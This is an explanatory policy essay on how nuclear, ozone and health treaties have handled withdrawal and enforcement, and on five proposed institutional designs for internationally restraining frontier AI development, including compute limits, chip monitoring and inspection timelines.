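Diplomats designed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran so that a veto could restore sanctions instead of blocking them. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any party to the deal that saw a serious breach could start a 30-day countdown. The sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started the countdown in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, called this invalid and refused to recognise it. The agreement allowed the sanctions to return despite their opposition, but it couldn't make them apply the sanctions.

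The Iran nuclear agreement began to fail in 2018, when the United States left it and restored its own sanctions. Iran started exceeding the agreement's enrichment limits a year later.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in two decades. *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*, from the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed News, reports that 23 of the board's 35 members voted in favour and that Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China can veto new measures in the Security Council.

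Iran's parliament responded by threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* reports the lawmakers' argument that inspections had helped Iran's enemies find targets and had brought Iran "not the slightest security". They have a point, since the United States and Israel did attack nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. However, Iran had also enriched uranium far beyond what its power reactors needed. In November the head of the parliament's security committee said parliament could quickly pass an exit law if the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Kommersant. The newspaper also reports that the Kremlin doesn't want Iran to leave.

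### How North Korea left

Article X of the NPT lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In early 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that might have shown how much plutonium the country had really made, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty. The UN Security Council called on it to reconsider, without threatening any penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. The next year it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

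That bargain collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day because, by its own count, it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Council in February. The Council discussed it on 9 April, the day before a new three-month notice would have run out, and took no action, largely because China objected.

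North Korea exploded its first nuclear device in October 2006, and five days later the UN Security Council imposed sanctions over its nuclear programme. The Council tightened the sanctions after later tests, and by the end of 2017 they banned most of the country's main exports, including coal, iron, seafood and textiles. North Korea carried out six nuclear tests in all and now has perhaps 50 warheads. In 2022 Russia and China vetoed further sanctions, and in 2024 Russia ended the work of the expert panel that reported on violations.

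The sanctions on North Korea may have slowed its nuclear programme, and its example may have discouraged others, since no other state has announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the sanctions came almost four years after North Korea left, when it already had a bomb. China, its main trading partner, feared North Korea's collapse more than its weapons. Military force was also very dangerous, because North Korean artillery could shell Seoul.

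The Council tried to learn from this. In a 2009 resolution, it promised to address any future notice of withdrawal "without delay" and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to take it back. If Iran gives notice, that will be the first test of these measures.

### Making it costly to stay out

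The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals penalised non-members from the start. Its parties stopped importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990. From 1993 they also stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and importing goods that contained them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these measures by showing that it was keeping to the protocol's limits.

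The trade ban hurt non-members more as more countries joined. If a refrigerator maker in a non-member country exported 60% of its output and members bought a tenth of those exports, the ban would cost the company 6% of its sales. If members bought nine-tenths, it would lose 54%. South Korea, which exported cars and household appliances, joined in 1992, and eventually every country did. The economist Scott Barrett credits the trade measures with much of this success, though the protocol's fund for poorer countries also helped.

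The threat was believable because carrying it out didn't hurt the members much. Substitutes were on the way, and manufacturers in member countries were happy to lose some competitors. China, by contrast, had a lot to lose from carrying out a threat against North Korea.

The parties treated Russia more gently when it said in 1995 that it couldn't stop producing the chemicals on time. They restricted its exports of the chemicals and tied international aid to its progress, and Russia closed its last CFC production in 2000. That approach suits a government that wants to comply but can't afford to.

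For AI, the closest equivalent would be to deny advanced chips to countries outside an agreement. Very few companies make these chips, so most countries would find it hard to stay out. But if the United States stayed out, the members would mostly be cutting themselves off from the leading AI developers.

### How great powers have ended arms agreements

No one could threaten the United States or Russia with a trade ban of that kind, and their arms treaties have mostly ended when one of them decided that it no longer benefited. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that each side would answer better defences with more missiles. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal, arguing that the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The day after the United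 States left, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which was meant to ban land-based missiles with several warheads but had never taken effect.

The predicted arms race did not immediately follow the withdrawal. The United States and Russia had signed a new treaty on warheads only weeks before. But in 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defences, so some of the harm from the withdrawal may have come 16 years later.

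The treaty on medium-range missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after years of accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty prohibited. Withdrawal was the strongest response the treaty offered, but it also freed Russia from the ban it was accused of breaking.

New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, had weakened well before it expired in February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped exchanging data, though both countries said they were keeping to the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*. The treaty allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two countries had already used. Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump ignored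 the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China.

China's arsenal had grown to over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each had roughly 4,000. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate". His concern about China is reasonable, but letting the limits on Russia lapse did not place any limits on China.

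No treaty has replaced New START. The day it expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore a high-level link between their militaries. The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026 promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. But the next day, according to Kommersant, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, whether with the United States alone or with China as well.

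Some smaller arrangements survive. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the United States and Russia still apply a range of Cold War measures to reduce nuclear risks. They have also agreed to notify each other before certain missile launches, as have Russia and China. All three could join a single notification agreement. A more ambitious step would be for each country to voluntarily limit itself to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would probably stay below that limit even if it loaded every launcher it has, so it would give up little by agreeing. Without inspections, Washington and Moscow would have to trust each other's restraint or rely on their satellites.

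The parties to the NPT couldn't put much pressure on them either. Their review conference failed in May 2026, mainly over Iran, as had the two before it. The Arms Control Association recalls that Russia objected in 2022 to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied, and that the United States blocked the 2015 text over a proposed conference on the Middle East. Under the consensus rule, a state can veto criticism of itself. Do Hung Viet, who chaired the 2026 conference, called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". That may be too strong while nearly every state remains in the treaty, but the conference clearly can't enforce it.

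### Leaving the World Health Organization

A withdrawal can also weaken an organisation by reducing its funding. WHO's constitution has no exit clause. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country had paid its dues for that year. President Trump gave notice in January 2025, citing WHO's handling of COVID-19 and the size of the American contribution. The United States left a year later without paying about $260 million in dues.

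WHO had few ways to respond. Its usual penalty for unpaid dues is to suspend a member's vote, which does not matter to a country that is leaving. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. The notice period gave it time to plan those cuts but did not replace the missing money.

### How much notice to require

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews the termination provisions of earlier treaties. None of the treaties it covers sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. The provisions mostly deal with a single state that wants to leave early. If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, the general law of treaties normally forbids it, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

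Finke recommends a fairly short notice period for withdrawing from an AI agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and three colleagues, would require a much longer one.

| Agreement | Notice | Condition | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
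| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Extraordinary events | North Korea |
| New START | 3 months | Extraordinary events | Nobody; it expired |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | Extraordinary events | United States |
| WHO, on American terms | 1 year | Payment of that year's dues | United States |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 1 year, after the first three years | None | United States, twice |
| Montreal Protocol | 1 year, after the first four years | None | Nobody |
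| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1 year | Extraordinary events; a state at war stays bound until the war ends | Nobody |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months | Extraordinary events | Not in force |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | 1 year | Proof that the state can no longer build dangerous AI | Not in force |

### Why leaving an AI agreement could be worse

A state can reverse some decisions to build weapons. South Africa dismantled six nuclear weapons before it joined the NPT in 1991, and inspectors later checked its account. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why a decision to build a dangerous AI model might be harder to reverse. Training the model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The files of the largest freely available models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training produces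 many copies. Even if a developer deleted every copy, nobody knows how to prove the deletion to another government.

So if a state left an AI agreement for a few months, trained such a model and then rejoined, the other parties could never be sure that the danger had gone. They would have to monitor even small groups of chips from then on. Other states might also leave as soon as the first one gave notice, which is a large part of why the draft treaty makes leaving difficult. This happened with the treaty banning landmines in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, decided to leave within a few months of each other.

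The comparison with nuclear weapons is a little less one-sided, because nobody can delete the knowledge of how to build a bomb either. But bomb makers still need uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for. Barnett's argument also depends on a model being dangerous enough to justify the monitoring, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how to measure when a model is that dangerous.

Finke assumes an agreement among NATO countries and China that caps the compute used in training. He suggests it last five years, while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the cap. If the parties couldn't accept the organisation's conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

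He bases the four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, which took about four months. His main worry is an outsider that obtains enough chips to catch up. If the parties had to give a year's notice, the outsider could be training for eight months before they were free to respond. But short notice also helps a party that wants to leave for bad reasons. It could prepare a data centre while still a member and begin a forbidden training run four months after announcing its withdrawal.

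The fixed term has a similar weakness. Finke points out that developers who expect the agreement to end would spend its final years preparing for a race. Judging by New START, governments may also reach the deadline without negotiating a replacement.

### The draft treaty's exit clause in North Korea's case

Under the draft treaty, a state that wants to leave must spend its year of notice proving that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must either send its AI chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, under the control of the treaty's council, or make them permanently unusable.

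A nuclear version of this clause would have required North Korea to surrender about 8,000 used fuel rods that had been in storage since the 1994 agreement. With a year's notice, the deadline would have been January 2004. But North Korea later said it had finished extracting the plutonium from the rods by the end of June 2003, less than six months after it announced its exit. Estimates put the amount at around 25 kilograms, about three times what the IAEA considers enough for one weapon. The clause would have made the breach obvious, but the Council had failed to act for reasons other than legal doubt.

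The draft also mentions placing important AI infrastructure in third countries from the start, so that others could seize or destroy it if a party left. A similar arrangement would have worked better with North Korea. If its fuel rods had gone abroad in the 1990s, it would have had to make new plutonium in a reactor that produced enough for roughly one bomb a year.

A simpler fix would be for the treaty to require a state that suspends its withdrawal to restart the notice period from the first day if it later decides to leave. This rule would work with any notice period, including Finke's four months, and under it North Korea would have had no basis for leaving overnight.

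### Whether strict exit terms keep powerful states out

The obvious objection to the draft's exit clause is that no great power would sign it. The United States would risk the most because it has the most AI computing power, and it insisted on a right to withdraw even when it joined the WHO. The phrase "extraordinary events" dates from the 1963 partial nuclear test ban. Governments have copied it many times because it lets them promise restraint while keeping the final decision.

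Finke largely accepts this objection. He expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most other subjects, and thinks a state that can't leave legally is more likely to cheat. Open withdrawal at least warns the others. No state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme while it was a party.

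Still, he thinks governments that are sufficiently afraid of AI will care less about keeping their freedom. If no outside state could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. States have already accepted this in the UN Charter, which has no exit clause, although its five most powerful founders received a veto in return.

Barnett believes that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI developers would also be willing to punish a violator, by force if necessary. North Korea is a reason to doubt this, because the United States, South Korea and Japan were all very worried about its bomb and still judged an attack too dangerous. Negotiators might therefore do better to make legal withdrawal fairly easy and concentrate on where the chips are. If the United States and China can find countries they both trust, each could keep some of its largest data centres there.

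## Designing a new international institution for advanced AI

The idea of putting dangerous infrastructure where no single state can easily seize it dates to 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan. Under the plan, an international authority would have owned the world's dangerous nuclear plants and spread them across several countries. It was the first attempt to put a dangerous technology under international ownership. The plan failed, and its failure still matters to anyone designing an institution for AI.

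### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to create a commission on atomic energy, made up of the Security Council's members and Canada. In March a group of American officials and scientists led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published the main idea behind the plan. They thought inspection alone would fail, because inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with its own uranium plant. Under a rule that only an international authority could own such plants, any nationally owned plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

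President Truman's negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the plan on 14 June. The authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States, which had about nine atomic bombs, would stop making them and give up its stock once the controls were working. Baruch also wanted swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

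Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. They would discuss international controls afterwards, and the veto would stay.

At the end of December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect, because the plan couldn't work without the Soviet Union, which could also veto it in the Security Council. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed regular inspections of declared plants, which states would continue to own. The United States and its allies thought this inadequate, although the IAEA does something similar today. The talks broke down in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

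Historians disagree about why the plan failed. Some think Stalin would have rejected any plan, since he had made a Soviet bomb a top priority in August 1945 and his first reactor started up in the month of the vote. Others blame the plan's terms. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs, and America's friends could have outvoted the Soviets in the authority. Acheson disliked the punishments Baruch proposed because he thought punishing a great power would mean war, whatever a treaty said about vetoes. A third group doubts that the United States wanted to give up its monopoly, and points out that the country tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll within weeks of Baruch's speech.

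The evidence about Stalin is strong, but nobody knows how he would have answered a more equal offer, because the United States never made one. Negotiators on AI face the same dispute about which step comes first. A state that is ahead wants verification before it gives anything up, while a state that is behind wants the leader to give something up first.

### Five designs for AI

Current proposals differ mainly in the obstacle they are meant to remove.

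| Design | Members | Powers | Trigger | Obstacle it is meant to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | States whose national rules meet its standards | Setting standards, auditing data centres, sharing benefits; members deny chips to others | A planned training run above a compute limit | Suspicion that other states are cutting corners on safety |
| Joint laboratory | The United States, its allies and companies; in another version, all signatories | Training the most advanced models itself | None: it works continuously | Competition between developers |
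| Conditional treaty | Any willing states | Audits, and a pause in development | A finding that a model's risks are unacceptable | Disagreement about how large the risk is |
| Superintelligence agreement | The United States and China at the centre, with as many others as possible | Banning large training runs and some research, monitoring chips | None: the limits apply from the start | Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence |
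| Coordinated slowdown | Leading companies first, then states | Outside evaluators and an agreed pace, without legal force | The companies' own decision | Each company's fear that its rivals won't slow down |

### An inspection agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes four linked institutions. Under the first, national regulation, a developer planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations would have to notify its government, and later also assess the risks and perhaps get permission. An International AI Agency would harmonise these national rules and check that states applied them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a state without rules certified by the agency couldn't import advanced chips. In the fourth, a joint project, the United States, its allies and companies would train the most advanced models.

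The arrangement depends on restricting access to chips. A company that ignored its regulator couldn't buy enough for a large training run, and a state that ignored the agency couldn't import them. Like the IAEA, the agency would also promote the technology and share its benefits, which would give states without an AI industry a reason to join.

Belfield expects the agency to grow slowly. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. An AI agency could similarly begin with national testing institutes that compare their methods, and later add remote monitoring and trial inspections of data centres. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive alternative in 2023. Under their proposal, an international body would certify whole countries, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does, without inspecting individual companies.

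Critics object that the nuclear analogy is weak because software spreads in a way that uranium can't. Chips also spread through smuggling. Gomes cites an American investigation into a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and a newer Nvidia chip between October 2024 and May 2025, or roughly 5,000 chips at about $31,000 each.

Belfield answers that the agency would control training, which needs expensive equipment and a lot of power, before any software exists to copy. He adds that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. His answer is good for the largest training runs, since 5,000 smuggled chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would need about a year and a half to reach his limit of 10^26 operations. However,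 it is weak for models that developers have already published. Belfield also concedes that his plan becomes much less attractive if better algorithms reduce the need for compute, or if developers learn to spread training across many small sites.

### A joint laboratory

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because none of them could afford its machines alone. Belfield makes a similar argument for advanced AI. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and he thinks a run 10,000 times larger is possible by 2030. Such a run would use tens of millions of H100 chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people, and would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He argues that a shared project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a large company or a single state. It would begin as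 a pilot, then absorb the remaining projects, and finally negotiate with adversaries.

CERN is an imperfect template because its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results public. A laboratory that trained the world's most dangerous AI models would have to keep many of its results secret, and its members' armed forces would be interested in them.

A joint laboratory might also speed up the race to develop advanced AI. It would pool the money, chips and researchers of several rich countries, giving China good reason to respond with a larger programme. Supporters can reply that merging rival projects leaves fewer competitors, so the laboratory could delay a model it thought unsafe without losing its lead. That is true only if no outside project is close behind. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed to solve this by making an international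 laboratory the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. But states would then have to stop everyone else from developing it, which is as difficult as enforcing a global ban.

### A treaty that waits for danger signs

Governments that think catastrophe from AI is likely and governments that think it is a fantasy could both sign a conditional treaty (a tail risk treaty for AI), because its demanding obligations would take effect only if agreed danger signs appeared. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends audits for any model trained above a compute limit. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

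Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt would cost a country $500 billion. A government that sees a 2% chance of the danger signs appearing would expect the treaty to cost it $10 billion, while an immediate halt would cost it the full $500 billion. A more worried government would expect a higher cost from the treaty, but would also think the treaty more likely to prevent a disaster.

The compute limit is only a first filter for deciding which models to examine, and it needs regular revision as algorithms improve. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft by Miotti and Wasil for an immediate moratorium, would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit.

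As with other tail risk treaties, the danger signs may come too late. Barnett points out that nobody can currently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. So a model that triggered the treaty would already exist, and its developer might already have copied it. Negotiators could choose earlier signs, such as a model that does most AI research. But companies are deliberately trying to build such a model, so the treaty would come into effect much sooner, and sceptical governments would be less willing to sign.

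### An agreement to prevent premature superintelligence

The most detailed proposal doesn't wait for danger signs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets limits on training that would apply immediately:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report; approval by American and Chinese inspectors; approved methods only |
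| Over 10^24 | Banned, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Over 10^23, to train an existing model further | Banned, with the same possibility of exemption |

These limits are far stricter than Belfield's. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so training it would have been illegal. People could still use existing models, but developers couldn't make large improvements to them. The proposal sets the limit low because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins and because better algorithms will make a model trained with 10^24 operations more capable every year. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have, since it required the great naval powers to scrap dozens of warships.

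A council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. Both would have to agree to any new measure, and either could veto a decision by the technical body that ran the agreement day to day. The agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or its training much cheaper. The authors think the halt might last for decades. Before lifting it, states might require, for instance, that researchers had been solving AI control problems for years and agreed on which methods work. The authors acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

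Many people's first objection to a pause is that it favours whoever cheats. A dishonest state could continue in secret while honest ones stopped, and might take the lead. Small research projects are particularly hard to find. Scher answers that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a cheat would eventually need a large and more visible computing cluster. He also expects that criminalising the research would reduce total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this estimate speculative. A secret project of that size would progress more slowly than an open race, but it would still lead everyone who had stopped. Scher's argument also gets much weaker once AI systems can do the scientists' work.

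### What happens when a state finishes a data centre

If a member of this agreement other than the United States or China built a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, the site would have to be monitored. The agreement requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Event | Who learns of it and who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
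| Chips are about to move to the site | The state tells the technical body, which has to approve the transfer | At least 14 days' notice |
| The site opens | The state adds it to its chip register, and the technical body coordinates continuous monitoring | Register update at least every 90 days |
| The operator plans a run of 10^23 operations | The technical body receives the code and data; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve | Before training starts; no deadline for the answer |
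| The operator plans a run of 10^25 operations | The ban applies unless the technical body grants an exemption, which either council member can veto | No deadline |
| A whistleblower reports a second, undeclared site | The United States and China must both approve an inspection | No deadline for the decision; access within 24 hours after it |

If a state follows the rules, the technical body learns of a data centre at least two weeks before the chips arrive. If inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off.

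The undeclared site is harder. If it also has 10,000 H100s, it could pass the 10^22 limit in about 42 minutes and the 10^24 limit in under three days. The host state may take 24 hours to admit the inspectors, so the United States and China would have less than two days after training starts to learn of the site and agree on an inspection. With 100,000 chips, the site would reach the upper limit in seven hours, before the inspectors could enter.

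The authors set the upper limit below the level they consider dangerous with current algorithms. At 10,000 chips, the site would need about nine and a half months to reach 10^26 operations. The low limit therefore gives other states time to act on a breach, but better algorithms would reduce that time.

The procedure has a larger gap if the suspected site is in China or the United States. Each could veto an inspection of its own territory, a power that Baruch wanted to deny the great powers. The other would have to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers, which the agreement forbids governments to obstruct or punish. It could also treat a refusal as evidence of cheating. But the veto is probably necessary, because neither country is likely to join an agreement that lets its rival order inspectors into its military data centres.

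Under Belfield's plan, the company would report the data centre to the national regulator first, and the international agency would audit the regulator's work. He sets no deadlines. A state that hid a site would risk losing its supply of chips. A conditional treaty would require audits only when a developer trained a model above the limit, so the data centre alone might not trigger anything.

### Slowing down together

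Companies can change their plans in weeks, whereas a treaty takes years. In a July 2026 letter, employees asked for a coordinated slowdown. That September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

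Evaluators inside a company could see a dangerous project before it appeared in any public report. They would also gain experience that a later inspection agency could use. But nothing would force a company to follow their advice. An agreement among companies to limit the pace of development may also be illegal. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so the companies would probably need the government's permission. Outsiders may also suspect that the leading companies want to protect their position. The government could answer both concerns by setting the pace itself after hearing from smaller developers and the public, but that would mean regulating the industry, which the Trump administration has resisted.

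The time gained by a slowdown among American companies would also depend on how far behind their rivals were. The 2025 paper proposing the draft superintelligence agreement estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. If both countries paused, a third might catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a voluntary slowdown would be useful mainly for gaining time to negotiate something stronger.

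### Capture and oppression

An institution strong enough to stop a superpower's AI project could also abuse its power. Under the draft superintelligence agreement, officials could decide which research was illegal, interview scientists and monitor where they worked. The director-general could change the limits on training for 30 days without the council's approval. Most member states would have no vote on the council, so the United States and China could use safety as an excuse to keep chips from competitors.

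The authors accept that the agreement creates some of these risks but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They would limit abuse by defining the institution's powers narrowly and having several countries oversee it.

This comparison depends on superintelligence arriving fairly soon. Someone who expects it in 50 years would be accepting new surveillance now to guard against a distant danger. An independent court could hear appeals from researchers, and the institution's strongest powers could lapse unless states renewed them. But letting powers lapse would repeat the weakness of New START, which expired without a replacement.

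Belfield's agency would have fewer powers, but the industry might capture it because the agency would have to promote AI as well as regulate it. The United States had this problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear energy until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate body. An AI agency could separate the two jobs from the beginning, although poorer states might worry that the half promoting AI, which is meant to help them, would receive less money.

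### Whether governments are losing the ability to act

Barnett, who helped to write the draft superintelligence agreement, thinks governments may wait until they can no longer restrain AI. He lists 15 developments that could take this ability away and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. A new government could reverse others, such as a refusal to allow inspections.

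By some estimates, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with 10^24 in about four years, and at the faster rate in just over one. An institution designed to monitor a few huge data centres would then have to monitor thousands of small ones.

Barnett therefore recommends easier steps now that would be useful for almost any of the five designs. Governments could locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also stop the spread of chipmaking equipment. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, so a register of chips would be fairly easy to start.

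He admits that nobody can identify the point of no return. A cautious government may see that as a reason to act early, but a sceptical one can reply that someone could make the same argument in any year.

### Whether national rules are enough

The Trump administration wants each country to regulate AI for itself. This is more practical than it may seem, because a handful of companies train the most advanced models and most of them are in the United States or China. Two national laws could cover nearly all of them, and national regulators already have courts and police to enforce their decisions. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, proposes national licensing that would require a company to get approval before it develops a system and again before it releases one. He would also ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

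Any international design would need national laws of this kind, since an agency can only check whether a state enforces rules it already has. But each government would still have to trust that the other was enforcing its law. Ansari found that American, European and British rules had all relied on developers' own reports of how much compute they used, with no independent technical check. Governments can also revoke national rules quickly. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that required American developers to report their largest training runs. If the requirement had been in a treaty, he would at least have had to give the other parties notice.
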